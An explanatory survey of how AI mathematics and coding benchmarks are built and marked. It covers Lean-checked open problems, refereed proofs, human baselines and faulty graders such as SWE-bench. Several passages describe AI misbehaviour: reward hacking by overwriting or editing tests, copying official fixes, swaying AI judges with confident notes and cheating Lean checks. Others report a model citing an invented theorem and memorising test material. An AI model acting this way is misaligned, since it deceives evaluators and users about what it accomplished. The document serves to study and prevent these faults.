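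Phan and colleagues say a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a system can do research independently. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham accepts that important tasks seldom have short right-or-wrong answers, and he considers the usual format obsolete, with its short text questions and easy marking. But he defends tests of reasoning as a way to find out why systems fail at larger tasks. If an AI system fails at a research project, a separate reasoning test can help show whether poor reasoning was the cause.

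Some evidence from outside the exam supports FrontierMath. When OpenAI announced Astra's score of 97.6%, it also said the model had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. One case can't show that the score predicts contributions to research, but it counts against the idea that models had only learned to produce exam answers.

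However, the exams don't all measure the same expertise. In OpenAI's table, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by about ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4 but trails it by about eight on HLE with tools. HLE covers far more subjects, many of them obscure, so breadth of knowledge probably explains some of the reversal. HLE also has more doubtful answers in its key, and errors there may explain some of it too. A mathematician choosing between the two models would do better to look at FrontierMath than at an average of the two exams.

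## Unsolved problems as test questions

An answer key can contain errors that make graders mark correct answers wrong, and it can leak into training data, where models may memorise it. A designer can avoid both problems by asking questions that nobody has answered, because these have no answer key. If people have seriously tried to solve a problem and failed, the designer has direct evidence that it is hard for people. A correct solution would also add to what mathematicians know.

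### Marking without an answer key

The designer still has to decide whether a proposed solution is right, and one way is to require a formal proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in its own language. Every step must follow from the axioms or from a theorem that already has a Lean proof, and a small core program, the kernel, rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone writing a Lean proof therefore has to supply the arguments that an ordinary paper could skip with the phrase "by standard arguments".

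If a problem asks for an object, a program can test the object directly. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, so blind search is hopeless. But a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

The third method is to have experts read the proof, as referees do for a journal. This works for nearly any problem, but it is slow, and the experts can disagree.

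### Tao's complaints about announced results

AI systems solved several well-known open problems in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complained that most evidence of this kind did not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computation they used, how much people helped, or how closely the problem resembled earlier work.

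If a company announces that its model has solved three open problems, readers need to know how many it tried. Solving three out of five would be astonishing, but if the model tried 5,000, the three may just have been the easiest. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a benchmark can address most complaints about such announcements. A list of problems fixed in advance shows how many the model failed, a fixed budget shows the cost, and a published harness with no human involved rules out hidden help. They also object that companies try their models on different problems, which a shared list would fix.

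A controlled test does not address the last of Tao's complaints, contamination with earlier work. Using open problems partly addresses it because there is no complete published solution to copy, but the main ideas may already have been published.

### FrontierMath Erdős

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them, and in August 2026 it listed 652 as open. Bloom had previously criticised their use as a benchmark because they vary so much. Some are central to a field, while others were obscure until the website revived them and turned out to need only a small change to a known technique. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom therefore chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it.

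A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A program called Comparator checks the proofs and is designed to catch cheating. For example, a submitter could write "sorry" in place of a missing step in Lean, or redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Comparator requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. It does this on a separate system, so a model can't cheat by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

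Epoch AI published the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Yet OpenAI reports that Astra gets close to full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures.

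| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1, sets with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 74, nearly two-colourable graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126, prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571, growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

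The first conjecture, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős proposed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

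More attempts helped with only a few problems. Astra solved two of the conjectures every time, but 172 completed attempts at 56 others all failed. When success rates vary this much between problems, the average is a poor guide to pass@k. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run.

The $10,000 figure is calculated as if every failed attempt stopped at $300, but Astra's failures cost $545 to $572 each because OpenAI had not yet announced the model's prices and Epoch AI metered the run at a cheaper model's prices. To correct for this, Adamczewski and Bloom left out the same run's $405 disproof of the first conjecture.

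### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's other collection of unsolved problems uses checking programs instead of Lean because, as its *About FrontierMath* explains, some problems are hard to state in Lean, and nobody can predict how much work it would take to formalise an unknown solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. A model could therefore find a correct proof of an Erdős problem and still score nothing if it can't formalise that proof in Lean.

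A checking program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution that the programs could accept. If so, a perfect system could solve only 30 to 45 of the 50 problems in the July 2026 version. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this problem, because a model can disprove a false conjecture.

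The programs can also be wrong. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs would not reliably recognise a correct solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* records these changes and also shows how hard it is to decide who solved a problem. On 11 August, Epoch AI credited people with a result in algebra about the Mathieu group M23, because one of the mathematicians said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix of order 668, which three people and Claude had found. In September, it introduced a third label, "human + AI". Tao's complaint about undisclosed human help therefore also applies to a fixed list of problems once outsiders can submit solutions.

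Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, and by September OpenAI was the only buyer. A buyer can generate candidate solutions in bulk and keep whichever passes. This would make the score on an ordinary exam meaningless, but a solution to an unsolved problem is still a discovery, so it mainly harms comparisons between companies. Epoch AI publishes no percentage scores for this collection, and it retires each problem once someone solves it.

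### First Proof

First Proof, run by a group of mathematicians, uses problems that are new to the models. Each contributor supplies a problem from their own research, with a short proof that has never appeared online, so the organisers know that the problem is solvable and roughly how hard it is.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten questions in February and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Anyone could take part. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, AI models collectively solved at least six, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check and it could be hard to tell how much people had helped.

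*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch of problems, which the organisers tested themselves. Four systems each had 24 hours to attempt ten problems without human input, using only publicly available models. Thirty experts refereed the anonymised solutions, with two or three reading each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

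The referees caught errors that would fool a quick reader. In one proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contained no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the model had to prove. Lean would have rejected this proof, because a Lean proof can't cite a theorem that doesn't exist. But referees can also judge things that Lean doesn't check, such as whether a proof is readable and credits earlier work.

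Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Without a penalty for wrong answers, a system loses nothing by submitting a failed proof, which experts must then read. The third batch, in October, therefore introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. If a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, a system would do best to answer only when it was more than 50% confident.

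The table covers the four systems in the second batch and three of the five in the third.

| Batch | System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Second | UCLA's harness | 5 | $4,799 |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Second | Princeton's Momus | 1 | $1,014 |
| Third | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
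| Third | A system built on Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

ProofCouncil might have solved seven in the second batch, but server errors stopped it from submitting an answer to one problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved.

### What $1,888 bought that $36 did not

ProofCouncil is a harness that calls a model many times and has models check one another's work. In the third batch it was built on Astra, so its result can be compared with Astra's. ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much as Astra alone and solved two more problems. Astra alone cost about $5 per problem solved, and each extra solution from ProofCouncil cost about $926. First Proof (2026) also reports that referees found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and in four of Astra's.

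For a mathematician stuck on one important lemma, $926 may be worth paying, but the comparison is weak evidence about computation in general. If ProofCouncil solved everything that Astra did, the systems differed on two problems, and chance alone would favour ProofCouncil on both a quarter of the time if the systems were equally good. The harness also changed both how the model worked and how much it computed. To separate these effects, the organisers would have to give Astra $1,888 to spend on plain repeated attempts and find a way to choose among the resulting proofs, since no answer key or proof checker could do it.

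Other entries show that spending more does little by itself to improve results. In the second batch, UCLA's harness was built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and cost 41 times as much as that model, but passed the same five problems. In the third batch, the Kimi K3 system, whose underlying model anyone can download, cost more than ProofCouncil and made major errors in every solution.

### Where the method is weak

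When most systems score zero, a benchmark can't rank them. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of the 68 Erdős conjectures would still score zero about half the time, so the four models that tied in September may differ considerably in ability. Astra's lead of two conjectures is small, but it solved the same two repeatedly, which is better evidence of a real difference.

A formal statement can also fail to match the intended problem. One of the Erdős conjectures is that, for every whole number n greater than 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. If someone had typed "greater than 1", a model could have disproved the statement in one line. At n = 2 the sum would have to be 2, but three different fractions of this form add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. Lean would accept that disproof because it doesn't check whether the formal statement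 matches the original problem. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public library of formalised conjectures. AI wrote the other 18, and although Bloom reviewed them, Epoch AI warned at launch that errors might remain.

An open problem may also be closer to solved than it looks. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that even a famous one may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods. Three systems in First Proof's second batch solved a new geometry problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result by the same mathematician, and one of them followed that proof almost line by line without crediting it.

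A tester could withhold the literature to find out what a system can do without it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a proposal by the mathematician Peter Sarnak to have a theorem prover decide the Ramanujan conjecture, which mathematicians have already proved, from its elementary statement alone. That would be a purer test of invention but would require a system trained without the relevant mathematics.

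Most other fields have nothing like Lean. A new theory in biology may need years of experiments, and no program can check it line by line. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems in science, uses AI models as judges. It reports that GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four of its runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%. Even perfect consistency would not show that the grades were right. In mathematics, too, these benchmarks test only whether models can solve problems that people have posed, and much of a mathematician's work is finding good questions.

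### How quickly the problems ran out

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It also published Lean versions of many proofs and reported how many problems it had attempted, which answers part of Tao's complaint.

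The release solved many of the conjectures Bloom had selected for their difficulty at once. By 29 October, after about two months, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark began.

Once a solution is public, later models can learn it. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training cut-off and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained after October, that would leave 51 of the 68 conjectures. Earlier systems failed to solve these 51, so they are harder as a set than the original 68, much as if the designers had filtered the set against those systems. A better model could therefore score lower on the 51 than an older one did on the 68.

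First Proof uses new problems for each batch, and the next batch is due in January 2027. Supply is limited because a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year. Each batch also needs new refereeing, and old batches lose much of their value. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten second-batch problems with web search switched off. The solutions had been public for months by then, and switching off search does not remove what a model has already learned.

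## Measuring how people do on the same tasks

Many benchmark designers measure a human baseline, which is the performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. Without one, a system's score of 70% could be far above or far below what people manage. Benchmarks made up of problems that nobody has solved don't need a human baseline. The baseline depends on who the people are, what conditions they work under and how the designer combines their answers.

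"Humans score 100%" can describe groups with different average scores. Suppose three people try the same three puzzles and each solves a different one. Their average score is 33%, but someone solved each puzzle, so people can also be said to solve 100% of them. If the three had to submit one joint answer per puzzle, they would have one right answer and two wrong ones to choose from each time, and might do no better than one person alone. If each person instead failed a different puzzle, the average would be 67%, and a majority vote would score 100%.

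### What the ARC-AGI-2 figures count

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 per puzzle solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids (some puzzles have more than one), where an attempt was any view that lasted more than five seconds. A puzzle could go into the benchmark only if at least two people had each solved one or more of its test grids within two tries.

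The foundation has published several human scores for ARC-AGI-2.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Selected puzzles that met the two-person rule |
| 75% | Successful attempts at selected puzzles, grouped by puzzle |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids in selected puzzles |
| 62% | Successful attempts at individual test grids in all candidate puzzles |
| 60% | The average person, according to the launch announcement |

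The 100% figure follows from the selection rule, because the foundation excluded every puzzle that didn't meet it. If people had done much worse on the candidate puzzles, the foundation would have excluded more puzzles and still reported 100%.

ARC Prize's 2025 launch table lists two figures for people on ARC-AGI-2, 100% and an average of 60%, one above the other and both labelled "human panel". The corresponding figures for ARC-AGI-1 are 98% and 64.2%. A reader who compares only the top figures would conclude that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people, while the averages suggest that it is slightly harder. The 98% is also ambiguous, because it could be one strong solver's score or the share of puzzles solved by at least one person in a group. Chollet and colleagues say that two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. *H-ARC* (2024),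 an independent study that gave each public puzzle to about ten people online, found that 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

Kamradt's remark to Scientific American about pooling the answers of five to ten people also describes coverage, because someone would still have to pick out the right answer to each puzzle. If five people each independently have a 66% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one is right but only a 78% chance that most are.

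### Puzzles that most people fail

The main objection to the two-person rule is that it admits puzzles most people can't solve. If a share p of people can solve a puzzle and n people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

Chollet and colleagues say that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. The table uses ten.

| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | Chance that it passes |
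|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 99% |

A puzzle that only 10% of people can solve therefore gets into the benchmark about a quarter of the time. The number of these puzzles in the benchmark also depends on how many the designers wrote. If they tested 100 of them and 100 that 70% of people can solve, about 26 of the hard puzzles and nearly all the easier ones would pass, so the hard ones would make up about a fifth of the benchmark.

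The rule also makes the hard puzzles that pass look easier than they are, because they pass only when the group happens to do well. Among puzzles that one person in ten can solve, those that pass have an average of 2.3 solvers out of ten. A designer who used the same results to select puzzles and measure their difficulty would report a 23% success rate, but a new group would average 10%. The 66% and 75% averages may be somewhat too high for this reason.

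But the rule is a good check that a puzzle is sound. Nobody fills in a whole grid correctly by luck, so when two people independently produce the intended answer, the examples must contain enough information to find it. *H-ARC* argues more broadly for counting coverage, because one success shows that human intelligence can solve the puzzle. The foundation adds that more than two people solved many of the puzzles. This evidence supports its claim that people can solve everything in ARC-AGI-2, but not its description of the tasks as easy for humans. A system that scores 70% has already passed the average participant, though a chart with the human line at 100% would show it well behind.

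### The ARC-AGI-3 study

The foundation ran smaller sessions for its games three times a week at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. ARC Prize gives 458 participants in its later account of the data and does not explain the difference.

Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game finished. People played each game once, with no instructions beyond those the AI systems received. They could restart the level they were on but could not return to earlier ones. The organisers asked them to wrap up each game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. A typical attempt took 7.4 minutes.

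A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. When a game fell short, its developer studied recordings to find where players got stuck, then revised it. The technical report says exactly ten people tried each game, but 2,893 attempts at 414 candidates is an average of about seven, so some candidates must have had fewer than ten.

The foundation counted an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions. It also discarded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, often dropping hard games to try more easy ones. It thought these players had misunderstood the bonus. But players earned $5 per finished game in a session of fixed length, so giving up quickly on a hard game could be the best way to earn money. Excluding these sessions makes sense if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but it probably raises the human success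 rate.

ARC Prize has released 342 recordings of people playing the 25 public games. The player finished the game in 145 of them (42%). Everyone finished r11l, but only 2 of 12 players finished sp80 and 2 of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. Many of those who didn't finish got close. In bp35, for example, at least ten players completed six or more of the nine levels.

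### What the critics say about the comparison

momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, read the technical report and called its headline comparison, 100% for people and under 1% for AI, "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen measures that would produce the result they wanted. The two figures do measure different things. The first is the share of games that at least two people finished, and the second is an average score that also penalises wasted moves. By reading values off the report's graphs with an AI model's help, momom2 estimated that people would average between 40% and 80% if the same formula marked them.

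The released recordings make this estimate plausible. Five of the public games had ten players each, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. Even with full marks for every completed level, those players would have averaged about 67% across the five games, and slow play would have lowered that. But the leading models scored 0.5% or less at launch, so scoring people and models with the same formula would still have shown a very large gap.

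In April 2026, ARC Prize responded to criticism of its scoring by releasing the recordings and changing its baseline from the second-best player to the median. It kept its core claim that at least two people, and typically five or more, had beaten each game. In the public set, 16 of the 25 games had five or more finishers.

The new baseline still leaves out anyone who did not complete the level. All ten players completed the last level of r11l, so ARC Prize's rule makes the sixth-best player the baseline, which a system must match to get full marks. Only two of the twelve players completed the last level of sp80, so the baseline there is the slower of those two. The same score therefore requires a much better performance, relative to people, in some games than in others.

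The baseline also affects what it means to beat people. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces ARC Prize's announcement that the model "surpasses human performance on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels". That means Astra used fewer actions on those levels than the typical successful player, so some of the people who completed them may have used even fewer.

### Experts and skilled outsiders

On a specialist exam, the human baseline depends mostly on who takes it. On GPQA, specialists scored 65% and skilled outsiders scored 34% on the same questions. The outsiders spent more than half an hour per question on average, and guessing would have given them 25%. The specialists' score rises to 74% if one discounts clear mistakes they recognised afterwards.

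No single person scored 65%, because physicists answered the physics questions and biologists the biology questions. If a physicist scored 65% in physics and 34% in the other two subjects, and the exam divided its questions equally among the three subjects, they would score about 44% overall. A model that scores 60% would then be below the specialists in their own subjects but above any one of them on the whole exam.

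GPQA Diamond also shows how selection can inflate a baseline. The validating experts scored about 81% on this subset, but the designers had chosen its questions partly because those experts got them right. In 2024, OpenAI recruited a separate group of experts with doctorates, who scored about 70%. A model that scored 75% would beat the second group but not the first.

### The FrontierMath contest

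Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which about forty strong mathematics students and specialists competed in eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. Teams could search the web and write code but could not use generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the same questions.

| Competitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
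| o4-mini | 22% |
| All eight teams pooled | about 35% |

o4-mini solved 5 questions and the average team solved between 4 and 5. The pooled score counts a question if any of the teams solved it. Epoch AI calls this a form of pass@8 and notes that o4-mini had only one attempt. For a fair comparison with the pooled score, the model would have needed eight attempts too.

The average score, by contrast, may understate people's ability, because the advanced questions came from four areas of mathematics and no team had specialists in all four. A better-balanced team of equally able people might have scored higher. Epoch AI thought the fairest figure for the contest was between 20% and 30%.

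Epoch AI then tried to estimate a human baseline for the whole benchmark. About 70% of the contest questions were from the hardest of the three tiers, compared with 40% of the full collection. Reweighting the results by tier raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%, so Epoch AI suggested a baseline of 30% to 50%. But the same reweighting gave o4-mini about 37%, and it had scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier contest questions were probably easier than others in their tiers, which would make the human estimate too high as well.

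The contest also took place before Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems. If some of the contest questions had wrong answer keys, both the teams and the model may have lost marks for correct answers. That would affect the comparison between them less than it would affect the estimate of how much mathematics people can do.

### How conditions move a baseline

FrontierMath problems can take a researcher several hours or even days. A contest team had the equivalent of about 50 minutes of one person's time per question, while o4-mini typically needed 5 to 20 minutes. Epoch AI expects people would have done substantially better with more time, citing research on machine-learning tasks in which AI systems stopped improving after a while but people kept making progress. AI systems can therefore score higher than people under a short time limit but lower under a long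 one, and a designer who tests only one limit will miss this.

Payment affects both participants' effort and the reported human cost. The contest offered $1,000 to the winning team and $150 to those who won nothing, so even a team with little chance of a prize had some reason to attend, but less reason to work hard to the end. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize reported a human cost of $17 per puzzle because it had to pay people to attend, and only 70% of those who registered did. It believed the true limit was closer to $2 to $5. A system that costs $10 per puzzle is cheaper than a person at $17, but at least twice as expensive as a person at $2 to $5.

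Tools are harder to match between people and models. A web search helps a chemist who has forgotten a constant, and a code interpreter helps a mathematician with a long calculation, but a language model already holds much of what a search would find. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write in the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that crediting a model with what its harness adds is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, because a model's built-in tools are becoming difficult to separate from the rest of it.

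Memory is also part of the test conditions. People playing an ARC-AGI-3 game remember what they were thinking two moves ago. ARC Prize and OpenAI found that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored far higher when a harness preserved their earlier reasoning. Such a harness makes the models' conditions closer to those people play under, although no person has such an exact record of earlier thoughts.

### Standards for human baselines

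Most benchmark papers leave out details that readers need to judge a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Forty-nine included a human baseline. Only one of those stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution, although a small or blurred picture can make a question much harder for a person.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions and any important differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of reference. These details would let readers see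 where a comparison is unfair.

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same tasks, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The evaluator should report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, with a measure of uncertainty.

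Percentiles would remove much of the confusion over "100%", because a system at the 60th percentile has beaten most of the sample and lost to the rest. But they require far more people than most studies recruit. A group of ten has about a 10% chance of including anyone from the top 1%, so ten players per game can't show whether a system is better than almost everyone. The ARC-AGI studies tested hundreds of people, but each person saw only a small share of the tasks, and the participants were volunteers who could come to a testing centre rather than a representative sample.

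A fair comparison also needs the same number of attempts, the same marking rule and the same policy on discarded runs. ARC-AGI-2 gives people and machines two tries at each test grid, but its marking rules differ. ARC Prize requires a test-taker to get every test grid in a puzzle right, while the rule for selecting puzzles gave people credit for solving just one. About a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid.

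The other conditions depend on what the comparison is for. A psychologist who wants to compare reasoning should give people and models the same tools, or none. An employer choosing between a mathematician and a model should let each work in the usual way, with the usual software, and compare the results and costs.

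## Stopping systems from scoring without solving the task

A comparison between people and machines is reliable only if the marking is accurate. Marking is hardest for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent leaves behind results such as edited files or a changed booking, and the program that judges them can accept a failed attempt or reject a correct one.

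Suppose an agent has to repair a calendar program that treats every year as a leap year. If the grader checks only February 2023, a program that treats no year as a leap year will pass, although it is wrong in leap years. The agent might also copy the official repair from the project's stored history, or change the tests so that they always pass. If another language model judges the work, a confident note saying that the repair is complete may lead it to give a higher score. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, calls chasing the score without doing the engineering "reward hacking".

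The grader can also reject a correct solution. For example, a test that calls a function named "days_in_month" fails if the agent named its function "month_length".

### What SWE-bench Verified asked

SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark released in 2023, had both faults. It pairs bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the code people wrote to fix them. An agent receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the bug. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set already passes and is run again to check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent gets the mark only if every test passes.

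Programmers had written these tests to check one particular fix, not to judge other people's solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) therefore offered a subset that people had checked. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three examining each one, and OpenAI kept 500.

### Why OpenAI abandoned it

By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company asked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and gave each to at least six experienced engineers. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

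- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One original fix had dealt with three faults, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

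The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a model had struggled with, where faulty tests are concentrated. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If nobody could pass them, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model.

Some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 of them. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes word for word, so all had been trained on test material.

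Contamination distorts scores more when tests are too strict. A model that has seen the official fix can reproduce the name the hidden test expects, while a model that programs better but hasn't seen the fix may fail. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month rise, so a rise of that size could no longer show that models had become better programmers. Memorisation may not have caused the rise, because a model can sometimes infer a name from a project's conventions. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

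### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

OpenAI had audited problems that a model often failed, so its audit was poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad work. METR looked for such tests in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points below their benchmark score.

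METR made the adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. It divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected patches did not fix the fault or broke other code, but others were just badly written, so the gap does not measure how often the tests passed broken code. Unlike human contributors, the models also could not revise their patches after criticism.

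METR also had the maintainers review some patches that the tests had rejected. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 problems, compared with OpenAI's 59.4%. The gap may be partly because OpenAI had selected problems that a model kept failing. Its engineers also asked whether the tests could reject working code, whereas METR's maintainers could reject working code because of its style.

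### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, and leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks to be broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

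For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little. Most of the other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions. If those had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 75%, so the score of 80.3% means that models passed some of them by guessing well, remembering the fix or copying it.

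### Two audits of agent benchmarks

Faulty grading is common in other benchmarks too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out an Agentic Benchmark Checklist with two central requirements. Task validity means that a system can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader awards the mark if and only if the system has completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven fell short on task validity, seven fell short on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

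The table shows how much some of the faults changed scores. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which was not one of the ten.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents could overwrite the tests | 100% possible with nothing solved |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Inaction counted as success on some tasks | 38% for doing nothing |
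| CVE-Bench | Attacks on websites | The grader took signs of an attack as proof that it had worked | About 33 points too high |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics chips | Test data always had the same shape and layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Using a desktop computer | Websites had changed since release | 28 points too low for one agent |

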